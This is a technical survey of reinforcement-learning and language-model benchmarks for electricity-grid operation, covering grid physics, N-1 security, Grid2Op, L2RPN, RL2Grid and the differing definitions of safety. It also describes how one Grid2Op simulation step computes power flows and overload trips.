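# Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in power-system operation, and what small test networks can and cannot show about safety

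## How a transmission grid is run, and how an agent is trained to run one

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards based on the results. Since 2019, researchers have applied it to a daily task of electricity control rooms, keeping the current on every high-voltage line below the line's limit. That year the French grid operator RTE launched a public competition, Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), and later released an open-source simulator, Grid2Op. Agents train in simulation because they learn partly by making mistakes, which would be unacceptable on a live grid. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, each of which consists of a model network, a set of scenarios to simulate on it, and a score. Most of the model networks have between 14 and 118 substations, while a national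 transmission grid has thousands.

### The grid and its limits

The transmission grid moves bulk power over long distances at roughly 100,000 to 765,000 volts. Distribution grids then carry the power at lower voltages to homes and businesses. A transmission system operator (TSO) runs the transmission grid. RTE does this in France and TenneT in the Netherlands, while Germany has four TSOs, each covering its own area.

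The nodes of this network are substations, where lines meet, generators feed power in and loads draw it out. At this scale, a load is a whole town. Inside the substation, each line, generator and load attaches to a busbar, a heavy conductor that serves as their common connection point. With everything on one busbar, the substation is a single electrical node. If an operator moves some elements to a second busbar and keeps the two busbars disconnected, the substation becomes two nodes, and current that used to pass straight through has to take another route.

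Power spreads over all the paths open to it, with more flowing along those with less resistance, so nobody can send it from a chosen generator to a chosen town. An operator can change which elements are connected to each other and how much power enters or leaves at each node. The laws of physics then determine how much power flows along each path.

Heat limits how much current a transmission line can carry. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), a white paper that introduced the L2RPN task to machine-learning researchers, explains this with the formula P = I²R. The heat in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so 10% more current means 21% more heat. As the metal heats up, it expands and the line sags. If it sags far enough, current can jump to the ground or to an object below, which the white paper gives as the cause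 of the 2003 North American blackout. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and engineers express its loading, ρ, as the current divided by that limit. A line with ρ above 1 is overloaded, but it can usually stay in service for a short time, which gives the operator some time to find a remedy.

Operators must also keep voltage close to its nominal value. They must match generation to demand from moment to moment, or the frequency drifts away from 50 hertz (60 in North America). In the L2RPN competitions, the simulator handles both, and the agent manages overloads.

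### What an operator does about an overload, and what it costs

Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies by cost. Switching a line in or out and splitting or coupling a substation's busbars are the cheapest. Changing the output of generators costs more, and disconnecting customers costs the most.

The two cheap remedies are topology actions, which move power onto other paths. They cost almost nothing because the operator only has to work a switch by remote control, but they carry some risk. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, obliges TSOs to weigh the danger of a failure or short circuit when they change the topology. Switching also causes wear, and Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) note in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark that university researchers built on Grid2Op with several TSOs, that engineers still debate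 how often operators can safely switch a component without degrading it.

Changing generation is the main expense in relieving a bottleneck. In redispatch, the operator orders a controllable power station on the crowded side of the bottleneck to produce less than planned and another on the far side to produce more. Curtailment means cutting the output of wind or solar plants. In Germany, the network operator pays the owner of a curtailed wind farm the income the farm would otherwise have earned. *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026), from the German grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts the country's congestion costs for 2025 at about €3.07 billion. Conventional redispatch accounted for €1.18 billion of that and compensation for curtailed renewables for €433 million; most of the remainder paid for reserve power stations. Curtailment removed 3.5% of the year's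 renewable output. Across the EU, TSOs spent €4.3 billion on such measures in 2024, according to *Transmission capacities for cross-zonal electricity trade and grid congestion management* (2025), a monitoring report by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

A real control room has more tools than these. The EU rulebook also lists using special transformers to push power from one line to another, adjusting direct-current links, trading between market zones against the congested flow, and postponing maintenance. The benchmarks give an agent only some of a control room's tools.

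### How one trip leads to others, and N-1 security

If a town draws 120 megawatts over two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100, then each line carries 60 and has a loading of 0.6. If lightning trips one line, the other has to carry all 120 megawatts, and its loading rises to 1.2. Unless someone acts in time, that line trips too and the town loses power. In a meshed grid, where many routes connect any two points, the power would shift to other lines and might overload them. A series of overloads and trips like this is called a cascade, and it can black out a region that had ample generation throughout.

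Whether a loading of 0.6 is safe depends on what happens after the next fault. Under the N-1 security rule, where N is the full set of elements, the grid must stay within its limits after losing any single line, transformer or generator. EU rules require each TSO to keep a list of contingencies and simulate them at least once every 15 minutes. The grid is in its "normal state" only if it is within limits now and would remain so after any listed contingency, counting the remedial actions available to the operator. If it is within limits now but a listed contingency would break one despite those actions, it is in the "alert state". If a limit is already violated, the grid is in an emergency. The two-line town's grid is in the alert state unless, for example, a local power station can quickly take over 20 megawatts of the supply.

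A grid can satisfy N-1 even if a fault would cut off some customers. In *Risk-based approach to the Optimal Transmission Switching problem*, Jeanson and Tindemans (2025) describe N-1 as a rule about risk, under which no likely fault may leave the operator without control, and likelier faults must have milder consequences. They consider an area like the town above, where the loss of either line overloads the other. The operator can arrange redispatch in advance, which costs money whether or not a fault occurs, or open a connection inside the area so that each half is supplied by its own line. A fault on either line then blacks out half the town but overloads nothing, so it does not spread. TSOs accept such arrangements mainly in the lower-voltage parts of their networks. They keep the main grid meshed because too much depends on it.

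In their survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) observe that the basic L2RPN rules amount to an N-0 standard. An agent meets this standard if the grid is within limits in its current state, regardless of what the next fault would do. Later competitions added an opponent, a part of the simulator that disconnects lines without warning. This pushes agents towards more cautious behaviour, but it does not check every contingency on a list.

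### Reinforcement learning and the grid as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning needs a precise statement of the task, and the usual form is a Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states. In the grid task a state holds the load and generation at each node, the loading of each line, and which element sits on which busbar;
- a set of actions, such as "move this line to busbar 2" or "lower this generator by 10 megawatts";
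- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier;
- a reward r(s, a), the number the agent receives after each step;
- a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, which shrinks rewards that lie further in the future.

The agent chooses actions according to its policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one run through a scenario, which is a time series of demand and generation. The episode ends at the time limit or at a simulated blackout. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards over the episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

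The agent influences only part of what happens. Demand, wind and sunshine change whatever it does, and it has to cope with them.

The reward strongly affects what an agent learns. In RL2Grid, it is a weighted sum of three terms: one for each step the grid survives, one for the spare capacity on the lines (negative when they are overloaded), and one for the costs of redispatch and lost energy. The designers choose the weights, which in effect set how much money the agent will spend to avoid a given overload. After a blackout, the agent loses the rewards it would have collected in the rest of the episode, but it receives no further penalty unless the designers add one.

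The discount factor γ has a similar but less visible influence. RL2Grid's episodes cover a month in five-minute steps. With γ at 0.99, a common value, a reward one day ahead (288 steps) counts for about 5.5% as much as the same reward now. An agent trained with that setting has little incentive to prepare for the next evening's peak, though such preparation is a large part of a human operator's job.

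Four algorithms appear often in this field, all combined with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters.

A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action in each state, which is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimated value, so the method suits problems with a fixed list of switching actions.

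Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. It limits how much a single update can change the policy, because a large change can ruin what the agent has already learned. It needs new experience from the current policy for each round of updates.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains an actor, which chooses actions, alongside a critic, which estimates how good they are. It also rewards the actor for varying its choices, so that it keeps exploring. Unlike PPO, SAC can learn from old experience.

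Tree search plans ahead by trying out sequences of actions on a model of the grid, so its plans can be no better than the model. It starts from the current state, explores the promising sequences further, and takes the first action of the best one. L2RPN entrants used the version from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, in which a neural network guides the choice of which sequences to explore.

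### The IEEE test networks

Most of this work uses the IEEE 14-bus and 118-bus cases, or parts or variants of them. Both cases come from a paper record of the American Electric Power system in the Midwest in 1962. The 14-bus case represents part of the system as it stood in February, and the 118-bus case represents part of it in December. A bus is an electrical node; in the simulators, each one starts out as a substation. The 36-substation grid used in several L2RPN competitions is about a third of the 118-bus case.

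Rich Christie of the University of Washington typed the 14-bus and 118-bus test cases into a computer in 1993. The source for the 14-bus case was "a much-Xeroxed paper version", according to the University of Washington's *14 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1999), and the case has no line limits. Christie worked from "a copy of a copy of a copy" for the 118-bus case, and he writes in *118 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1993) that its line limits "are made up".

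The test cases omit thermal limits, which are not needed for their original purpose of calculating power flows. A benchmark about overloads does need them, so its designers have to supply them, and the limits they choose largely determine how hard the task is and how safe an agent looks. Designers also change other parts of the networks. The original 14-bus case has 5 generators, according to ICSEG's *IEEE 14-Bus System*, a University of Illinois data page, while the version in RL2Grid has 6.

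Researchers still use the small IEEE test cases chiefly because real grid data is hard to get. Many countries treat their grids as critical infrastructure and keep the details secret (Kunkolienkar, Safdarian and colleagues, 2024, *A Description of the Texas A&M University Electric Grid Test Case Repository*). The IEEE cases are public, come in a standard format, and are small enough to simulate millions of times. Decades of earlier work used them, so results are easy to compare. But the Texas A&M collection also includes larger public models, among them invented but realistic grids of up to 82,000 buses and a version of the Polish grid from the winter of 2003–2004. A lack of large networks is therefore not the only reason that agents train on small ones. Another reason is that larger networks have more possible actions.

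### Why operators are interested

Running a transmission grid is getting harder. Wind and solar plants are often far from the towns that use their power, and their output changes with the weather, so flows vary more and are harder to predict. Van der Sar and colleagues cite TenneT projections that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%. New lines would help, but ACER finds that grid reinforcement is falling further behind the system's needs. In the meantime, TSOs pay for redispatch.

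Topology actions look like an obvious way to save money, but operators use them less than they could. Both of the TSOs in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) rely on staff to choose suitable topologies from experience. TenneT has begun using a tool called GridOptions to suggest them. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed even simple switching strategies could cut line congestion by 10–20%, but that the tool covered only eight substations and was too slow for anything but day-ahead planning.

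The obstacle is the number of combinations. For a substation with two busbars, Marchesini and colleagues count 2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1 possible reconfigurations, where L, G and D are the numbers of lines, generators and loads. The first term counts every way to divide these elements between the busbars, with mirror images counted once. The subtracted terms mostly remove arrangements that would leave a generator or load on a busbar without a line. One substation in the 14-bus network has four lines, two generators and a load, which gives 64 − 8 − 1 = 55 reconfigurations. In the 36- and 118-substation networks, a single substation can have more than 65,000, and the choices at different substations multiply. The full optimisation problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the computing time exploding as the grid grows. Marchesini and colleagues conclude that there is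 not yet a "tractable approach" to finding optimal topologies at scale.

Work from 2026 narrows that claim. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) uses data from TenneT and plans a full day's topologies exactly, including N-1 security. It chooses from a set of admissible topologies fixed beforehand and uses the DC approximation, a linear model of power flow that leaves out voltage. *Integrated Topology and Redispatch Optimization of Real-World Power Transmission Systems using Branch-and-Benders-Cut* (2026), from a project with all four German TSOs, optimises topology and redispatch together for the day-ahead stage. Conventional optimisation can therefore do more than the usual argument for reinforcement learning assumes. The remaining opportunity for reinforcement learning is close to real time, when a line is already overloaded,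 there are many topologies to choose from and the operator has minutes. A trained agent can propose an action almost at once because it does most of its computing beforehand.

An agent's speed is useful only if its proposals are safe, and nearly all the evidence about their safety comes from simulation. Suppose an agent runs a model network of 118 substations through every simulated month without a blackout. The TSO that might install it runs a grid many times larger, with real limits and unscripted faults. What can the TSO conclude about its own grid from the agent's success in simulation?

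## The simulated environments and what each one models

An agent can fail in a simulator only in the ways that the simulator models. If the simulator computes currents but not voltages, for example, no agent can cause a voltage collapse in it. To interpret a good score, a transmission system operator has to know which system the environment simulates, how often the agent acts, what physics links one step to the next, and which events count as failure. These details vary widely among the existing environments, which cover almost every level of the electricity system, from the high-voltage grid to the thermostat of an office building.

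### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Grid2Op is a framework for building environments. A user supplies a network, a set of scenarios and a list of rules, and the software turns them into a task in the standard format that reinforcement-learning programs expect. Grid2Op's documentation sets no limit on network size. Users can replace the program that calculates the power flow, choose between the full alternating-current (AC) equations and the DC approximation, and change the rules. A report that an agent survived in Grid2Op therefore means little unless it specifies the network and the rules.

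RTE has since moved the software to LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch, which lists it at "Sandbox", the entry stage for its projects. Version 1.12.6 came out in October 2026, so the developers still maintain it.

Most of the framework's early users came from the L2RPN competitions. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) traces the series from 2019, when entrants ran the IEEE 14-bus network and could only switch lines and split substations. According to the paper, the two 2020 editions were about robustness, the 2021 edition was about trust, the 2022 edition was about adaptability, and a 2023 edition in Delft repeated the 2022 task. The leading methods changed almost every year. A deep Q-network trained partly by imitation led in 2019. A method related to soft actor-critic led one of the 2020 editions and an evolutionary search led the other. An AlphaZero-style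 tree search led in 2022, and a version of PPO combined with hand-written rules led in Delft.

Some practices from 2019 outlasted that year's methods. Entrants had their agents do nothing while line loading stayed below a threshold, and Zetto and colleagues find the same rule in every later solution. Early agents also simulated their most promising actions before choosing one. Expert systems that involve no learning have taken several top-three places.

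In 2022, the organisers ran each team's last working model only once on a private set of scenarios, according to the competition's CodaLab page (2022). This guarded against agents that had merely fitted the test.

The series continued after 2023. AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, planned a competition in each of the three fields for 2026 (AI4REALNET, *AI Competitions*). RTE and TenneT are partners, and the project runs until March 2027, according to its coordinator, Bessa (2026, *AINETUS*). The power-grid challenge uses Grid2Op and a network of 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each episode covers a week in five-minute steps. In each of the network's three regions, an opponent disconnects lines on its own schedule.

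In each region, that opponent has a list of 6 to 10 lines that it may attack, and it tries roughly every 32 hours. If any line on the list is already out of service, the simulator cancels the attempt. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, a controller that has no learned decision rule and relies on optimisation and short simulations. To trigger this cancellation, the controller holds one line open in each region while loadings allow. Over 764 scenarios that the team ran itself, 62 attacks took effect with this tactic, compared with 2,378 without it.

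The number of completed scenarios rose only from 679 to 706, so most of the controller's success comes from other things. But those 27 extra scenarios have no counterpart on a real grid, where a storm can still hit a region that already has a line open. Krame Kadurha and colleagues also note that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the loss of the spare path that the controller has given up.

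Public data at national scale has begun to appear. LF Energy (2026) describes RTE7K, an open dataset of the whole French transmission grid with three years of topology changes, and CRESYM's *7K Challenge Kick-off* (2026) gives the size of the model as 7,000 buses. The dataset lacks the power entering and leaving at each node, which is needed to compute flows. The task in the first challenge, launched in September 2026, is to reconstruct these values. The organisers plan a later challenge on topology management with AI. The dataset cannot be used as a training environment until the first task is done.

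### RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR

L2RPN entrants each picked their own inputs and shortlist of actions, so when one agent beat another, it was hard to tell whether it had learned better or started from a better shortlist. RL2Grid removes that doubt by fixing the inputs, the actions and the reward. The grid operators RTE, Germany's 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO helped build it.

The benchmark has seven base grids: one with 14 substations, three with 36 and three with 118. All have planned maintenance, some also have an opponent, and two of the largest have batteries. Each grid has one task in which the agent redispatches and curtails. In the other 32 tasks, the agent changes the grid's topology, and these tasks get harder as the number of permitted actions grows.

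To choose those actions, Marchesini and colleagues sampled topology actions at random, spent 72 hours on a computer cluster measuring how long each one kept the grid running, and kept the highest-ranked ones. The easier level on the 14-substation grid allows 50 actions and the harder one 209. An agent in RL2Grid therefore starts with actions that have already been screened on the same network. A TSO would have to repeat this screening on its own grid, which has far more actions to sample. RL2Grid also supplies optional rules taken from operators' practice, such as doing nothing while the grid is operating normally, and versions of the tasks with explicit safety constraints.

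*MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) splits grid operation among several agents, because real grids have several control centres and even a single operator may divide its area. It divides the grid into zones with strong internal connections and few connections to their neighbours. An agent may see the whole grid or only its own zone and the lines that lead out of it. For redispatch, local agents handle curtailment and batteries, and one additional agent adjusts the remaining generators across the grid.

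On the 118-substation network, 11 agents share the topology task, but its difficulty is unevenly divided among them. One agent controls five substations and has 65,706 possible actions, nearly all at a single large substation, while its neighbour controls six substations and has 52 actions. Other agents have a few hundred or a few thousand.

Marchesini and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks classes L2RPN, RL2Grid and MARL2Grid-TR as "Large". That is fair compared with other reinforcement learning environments, but the French model has about sixty times as many nodes. The 118-substation network is also an odd hybrid. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes it as a modified IEEE 118-bus system meant to approximate the French power system of around 2035, so its wiring derives from the American Midwest grid of 1962.

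### Distribution grids, microgrids and buildings

Voltage is the usual concern on a distribution grid. It drops along the branching feeders as customers draw power and rises when rooftop solar panels send power back. Several environments model this kind of problem. MAPDN covers voltage control by several agents, PowerGridworld covers the control of distribution systems, and gym-ANM covers the management of a distribution network through the output of its generators. Python-microgrid, also known as pymgrid, models a smaller system, a site with its own generation, storage and demand. Marchesini and colleagues classify both gym-ANM and python-microgrid as small and report that neither lets the agent change the topology.

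The newer suite *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers several of these levels at once, with five tasks that range from bidding in a wholesale electricity market to running the microgrid of an AI data centre. Its simulators are written in JAX, a numerical library that compiles programs for graphics processors, so the simulation runs on the same chip as the neural network. Speed matters for safety testing because rare failures show up only in long runs. Training and evaluating the baseline agents of MARL2Grid-TR took roughly 120,000 processor-hours.

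Each PowerZooJax task keeps a separate record of safety violations. The data-centre task counts an unfinished computing job as a safety violation, along with overheated servers and a mismatch between supply and demand.

The building environments mostly model heat moving through rooms. In CityLearn, by Nweye and colleagues, agents control batteries, heating and cooling across a group of buildings. Sinergym, by Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, connects agents to EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator. *Vintix II* (2026) describes Sinergym's task as cutting energy costs while keeping the indoor temperature within a fixed range. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) counts 17 buildings in CityLearn's 2022 competition, nine in Sinergym and eight in BOPTEST, a similar test set. SustainGym also covers flexible demand on the customer's side of the meter.

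Two more papers widen this group. *Building2Building* (2026) addresses the shortage of test buildings with a program that converts any suitable EnergyPlus file into an environment. *Towards Affordable Energy* (2026) introduces DR-GYM, in which the agent is an electricity company deciding how much credit to offer customers for using less. The danger in DR-GYM is financial, since a run of price spikes can raise household bills.

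### Fast dynamics and optimal power flow

All the grid environments described so far use a steady-state calculation, which assumes that the grid settles after a change and gives the resulting power flows. A simulator with five-minute steps does not model the seconds after a short circuit, when generators speed up and slow down relative to one another. If they fall out of step, protective equipment disconnects them, and the grid can black out even if its calculated steady state was acceptable.

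Dynamic simulators instead solve differential equations for the machines and their controllers, and ANDES-Gym makes one of them available for reinforcement learning. Their output is harder to interpret. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues (2026) point out in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* that a failed run may mean a real instability, a numerical problem, a wrong parameter or a bad starting state. An agent trained in such a simulator could therefore be penalized for numerical or setup errors as well as for real instability.

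Another branch of the field uses problems that don't involve a sequence of decisions. Optimal power flow means finding the cheapest generator settings that respect every network limit, and the security-constrained version adds the N-1 rule. The US research agency ARPA-E (2022) set this problem in Challenge 3 of its Grid Optimization competition and promised teams realistic, large-scale cases. The solvers work offline on cases fixed beforehand, so the competition checks directly for N-1 security but doesn't test how a program handles the consequences of its previous decision.

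### Benchmarks for language-model agents

Three benchmarks that appeared in June 2026 test language models on the work of power engineers. The models receive a case and some tools, carry out a study, and submit a result that a program checks. They do not run a grid from minute to minute.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can find the worst double outages on a 39-bus network. The agent may check 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of lines with an exact calculation (in the DC approximation) and report 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of the four language models, found and reported an average of 30% of the 20 worst pairs. A simple script that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger by redispatch, although they had a tool for it.

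The benchmark also defines a "false-safe rate", the share of dangerous outages missing from the part of the report that the agent has backed with a calculation. This is close to what a control room would want to know. In the pilot, however, 52 outages count as dangerous and the report has room for only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 32 of them and score 62%.

Zhang and colleagues use dynamic simulations. In one task, the agent must repair the computer model of a solar plant whose controller reacts too aggressively, by changing four numbers in at most five attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, usually at the first attempt, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine. In another task, the agent must rank ten short circuits lasting 20 to 200 milliseconds by severity, simulate the worst three and test countermeasures. It succeeds if it completes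 every stage without breaking the rules on permitted actions. Zhang and colleagues measure the quality of the ranking separately. GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a success rate of 100%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, had a success rate of zero.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers a wider range of problems but models the physics in less detail. Its 41 families of short problems range from setting protective relays to scheduling microgrids. About half of the checking programs apply a textbook formula, the rest use a simplified model, and none calls a full simulator. The strongest agents already score near the maximum. Trashchenkov treated failure by every agent as a likely sign of an error in the task or its checker, and found a bug this way that earlier checks had missed.

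### Why "safe" means different things

The table compares the main environments. The last column lists the events that end an episode or, in environments where no event does, the quantity the designers use to measure harm.

| Environment | Maker | System | Physics and time step | What the agent decides | What counts as failure or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2RPN 2026 | AI4REALNET | 118 substations | AC power flow, 5 minutes | Topology, redispatch, curtailment, storage | No solution to the power flow, or redispatch that generators cannot deliver |
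| RL2Grid | Marchesini and colleagues | 14, 36 or 118 substations | AC power flow, 5 minutes | Topology, or generation and storage | Unmet demand, or a grid that splits apart |
| MARL2Grid-TR | Marchesini and colleagues | The same three sizes, several agents | AC power flow, 5 minutes | The same, zone by zone | The same |
| PowerZooJax, market | Pan and colleagues | 5 buses, 5 companies | DC, 30 minutes | Bids to sell power | Line overloads |
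| PowerZooJax, transmission | Pan and colleagues | 118 buses, 54 generators | DC, 30 minutes | Which generators run, and how hard | Line overloads, too little reserve |
| PowerZooJax, distribution | Pan and colleagues | 33 buses | AC, 30 minutes | Cutting or postponing six flexible loads | Voltage outside its limits |
| PowerZooJax, small devices | Pan and colleagues | 141 buses, 12 devices | AC | Batteries, solar inverters, flexible loads | Voltage, overload and device violations |
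| PowerZooJax, data centre | Pan and colleagues | One microgrid | Power balance and device models, 5 minutes | Computing jobs, cooling, battery, diesel, grid power | Power imbalance, overheating, unfinished jobs |
| CityLearn | Nweye and colleagues | 17 buildings (2022) | Heat and energy in buildings | Batteries, heating and cooling | Expected cost and energy use |
| Sinergym | Campoy-Nieves and colleagues | 9 buildings | EnergyPlus | Thermostat settings | Temperature outside its range, energy cost |
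| PowerAgentBench-SS | Mylonas and colleagues | 39 buses | DC, single moments | Which double outages to check and report; redispatch | Dangerous outages missing from the report |
| PowerAgentBench-Dyn, screening | Zhang and colleagues | Ten short circuits | Dynamic simulation | Which faults to simulate; countermeasures | Instability, or voltage out of range after the fault |

Suppose one agent never blacks out its grid, another keeps voltage within limits 99% of the time, and a third holds an office between 20 and 24 degrees. Each is safe by its own environment's definition. Together, these results would not show that reinforcement learning is safe for electricity systems, because they have no common unit and the harms are not comparable, ranging from an uncomfortably warm office to a cascading failure that can cut off power to a region.

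Results from two benchmarks may not be comparable even when both use the same network. PowerZooJax and RL2Grid both offer the IEEE 118-bus case. In PowerZooJax, the agent decides every half hour which power stations run, and the program records an overload as a cost. In RL2Grid, the agent acts every five minutes, and a line that stays overloaded trips and can start a cascade. Because PowerZooJax uses the DC approximation here, its agent cannot cause a voltage problem, and its half-hour steps would miss a ten-minute overload that fell between them.

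Even within the Grid2Op family, completion rates need to be adjusted for episode length before they can be compared. MARL2Grid-TR's episodes last four weeks on the two smaller grids and one week on the largest. An agent with a 5% chance of failing in any given week would complete 95% of one-week episodes but only about 81% of four-week ones, even though it runs the grid equally well in both.

The causes of failure also differ. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran an optimisation program on its own through their 764 scenarios, and it failed in 694. In 485 of those, the episode ended because generators could not carry out the redispatch within their limits while keeping supply and demand in balance. A survival rate does not distinguish these failures from a cascade of tripping lines.

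Most environments also score an agent by its average result. *Towards Affordable Energy* classes CityLearn, Sinergym and Grid2Op as "risk-neutral", meaning that the objective is the expected result over all episodes. DR-GYM can instead score an agent by its conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst few per cent of outcomes. The choice matters most where failures are rare but severe, as on a transmission grid. An agent that maximises the average will risk an occasional blackout if doing so saves enough the rest of the time.

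## One step of Grid2Op: the action, the power flow and the rules of failure

An episode in Grid2Op is a series of snapshots, usually five minutes apart. The agent observes one snapshot and chooses an action, and the simulator computes the next. The model is quasi-steady-state, meaning that each snapshot shows the grid after every disturbance has settled, with a constant flow on each line, and the simulator computes nothing in between. The information carried from one snapshot to the next includes the topology, the output of the generators, the charge of the batteries, and counters that record how long each overload has lasted and which equipment the agent may not touch yet.

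### Before the power flow

According to its source code, Grid2Op begins each step by checking that the agent's action does not contradict itself and is legal. Under the usual rules, an agent may reconfigure one substation and switch one line per step, and it may not change equipment that is on cooldown, a waiting period after an earlier change. If any part of the action breaks a rule, the simulator replaces the whole action with "do nothing". An agent that orders a permitted redispatch together with two line switches therefore loses the redispatch too, and must wait five minutes to try again. A human operator whose order was refused in this way could correct it in seconds.

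The simulator then reads the new demand and generation from the scenario, along with any scheduled outages. Grid2Op's documentation describes these time series as what would happen on a "copper plate", a grid whose lines could carry any amount of power. Supply matches demand at every step of the raw data. The agent chose its action before these numbers arrived, so it always acts on data that are one step old. The documentation includes the whole time series, with its future values, in the state of the Markov decision process because the next snapshot depends on it. The agent's observation excludes those future values.

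According to a Grid2Op tutorial, the simulator adjusts an agent's redispatch order so that the changes in generator output add up to zero and every generator stays within its limits. These include a ramp limit, the most that a generator's output can change in one step. Redispatch has no cooldown, and an agent may use any number of generators. The agent pays for each megawatt of redispatch at the marginal cost of the most expensive generator then running.

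Sometimes no combination of generator outputs satisfies all the limits, and the episode ends immediately. According to Grid2Op's error message, this is mostly caused by the agent's earlier redispatch, which has left some generators stuck at maximum output when demand rises. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested a bare optimisation program, and most of its failures were of this kind.

Curtailment can also end an episode. Grid2Op's documentation of its adjustable settings, *Parameters*, gives an example in which generators can add at most 100 MW in one step. If an agent curtails wind farms and charges batteries so sharply that these generators would have to add 110 MW, the episode ends. A designer can have the simulator trim the action to what is feasible, but the documentation calls this "a bit 'cheating'", because the simulator uses information about the next step that no agent has.

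The opponent acts last and receives the agent's action as input, so in principle an opponent could choose its target in response. An attacked line goes out of service, and the agent cannot reconnect it until the attack ends.

Marchesini and colleagues list these events in a different order for MARL2Grid-TR, with random faults first, then the agents' actions. The order affects the information available to the opponent but not the flows, because the simulator merges all the changes before solving the power flow.

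### The power-flow equations

At this point the simulator has a list of which lines connect which nodes and, for most nodes, how much power enters or leaves. It still has to find the flows. In an alternating-current grid the voltage at node i has a magnitude Vᵢ and a phase angle θᵢ, which measures how far its wave runs ahead of or behind the waves elsewhere. Power comes in two kinds. Active power does the useful work, while reactive power swings back and forth between the equipment's electric and magnetic fields. Reactive power delivers no energy, but it takes up room on the lines. Both kinds must balance at every node:

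Pᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Σⱼ VᵢVⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the net active and reactive power supplied to the grid at node i (generation minus load), and θᵢⱼ is θᵢ − θⱼ. The constants Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ come from the resistance and reactance of the lines. Reactance is the opposition to alternating current caused by a line's magnetic field. The sum includes node i itself and every node connected to it by a line.

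Each node has four quantities (P, Q, V and θ) but only two equations, so two of the quantities must be given. The scenario supplies P and Q for a node with only a load, and P and a target for V for a node with a generator. One node, the slack, has a fixed voltage and angle, and its generator balances the remaining power. This is mainly the power lost as heat on the lines, which is unknown until the equations are solved.

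The slack generator's output can therefore exceed its physical maximum. Grid2Op did not check for this before version 1.11.0. Newer versions can end the episode when it happens, but the option is off by default.

Because the equations are nonlinear, a solver starts from a guess and corrects it repeatedly until the errors are negligible. If the corrections never settle, the power flow has diverged. This can happen because the grid cannot carry the required power or because the numerical method failed, and the simulator ends the episode in both cases. If the solver succeeds, the current on each line is I = √(P² + Q²) / (√3·V), where P is the active power, Q the reactive power and V the voltage. Dividing the current by the line's thermal limit gives the loading ρ. A lower voltage therefore raises the loading even if the line carries the same power.

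The DC approximation simplifies all this with three assumptions: every voltage is at its nominal value, lines have no resistance, and the angles at the two ends of a line differ so little that the sine of the difference equals the difference itself. Reactive power then drops out, and the active power on the line from i to j is

Pᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

where x is the line's reactance and all quantities are in scaled units. The equation has the same form as Ohm's law for direct current, hence the name, although the grid still runs on alternating current. A computer can solve a linear system like this directly, without any guessing. Grid2Op's documentation recommends the DC setting for the early training of agents, because it is much faster, and notes that it is less precise. The default is the full AC calculation.

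### Overloads, automatic trips and cooldowns

On a real grid, protection relays disconnect a line that carries too much current for too long. The simulator imitates them with a few numbers, for which the source code of Grid2Op sets these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded steps allowed | 2 | A line trips in its third consecutive overloaded step |
| Threshold for an instant trip | 2.0 | A line above twice its limit trips at once |
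| Wait after an automatic trip | 10 steps | The agent cannot reconnect the line for about 50 minutes |
| Cooldown after the agent switches a line | 0 steps | The agent may switch it again in the next step |
| Cooldown after the agent reconfigures a substation | 0 steps | The agent may reconfigure it again in the next step |
| Substations reconfigured per step | 1 | More than one makes the action illegal |
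| Lines switched per step | 1 | More than one makes the action illegal |

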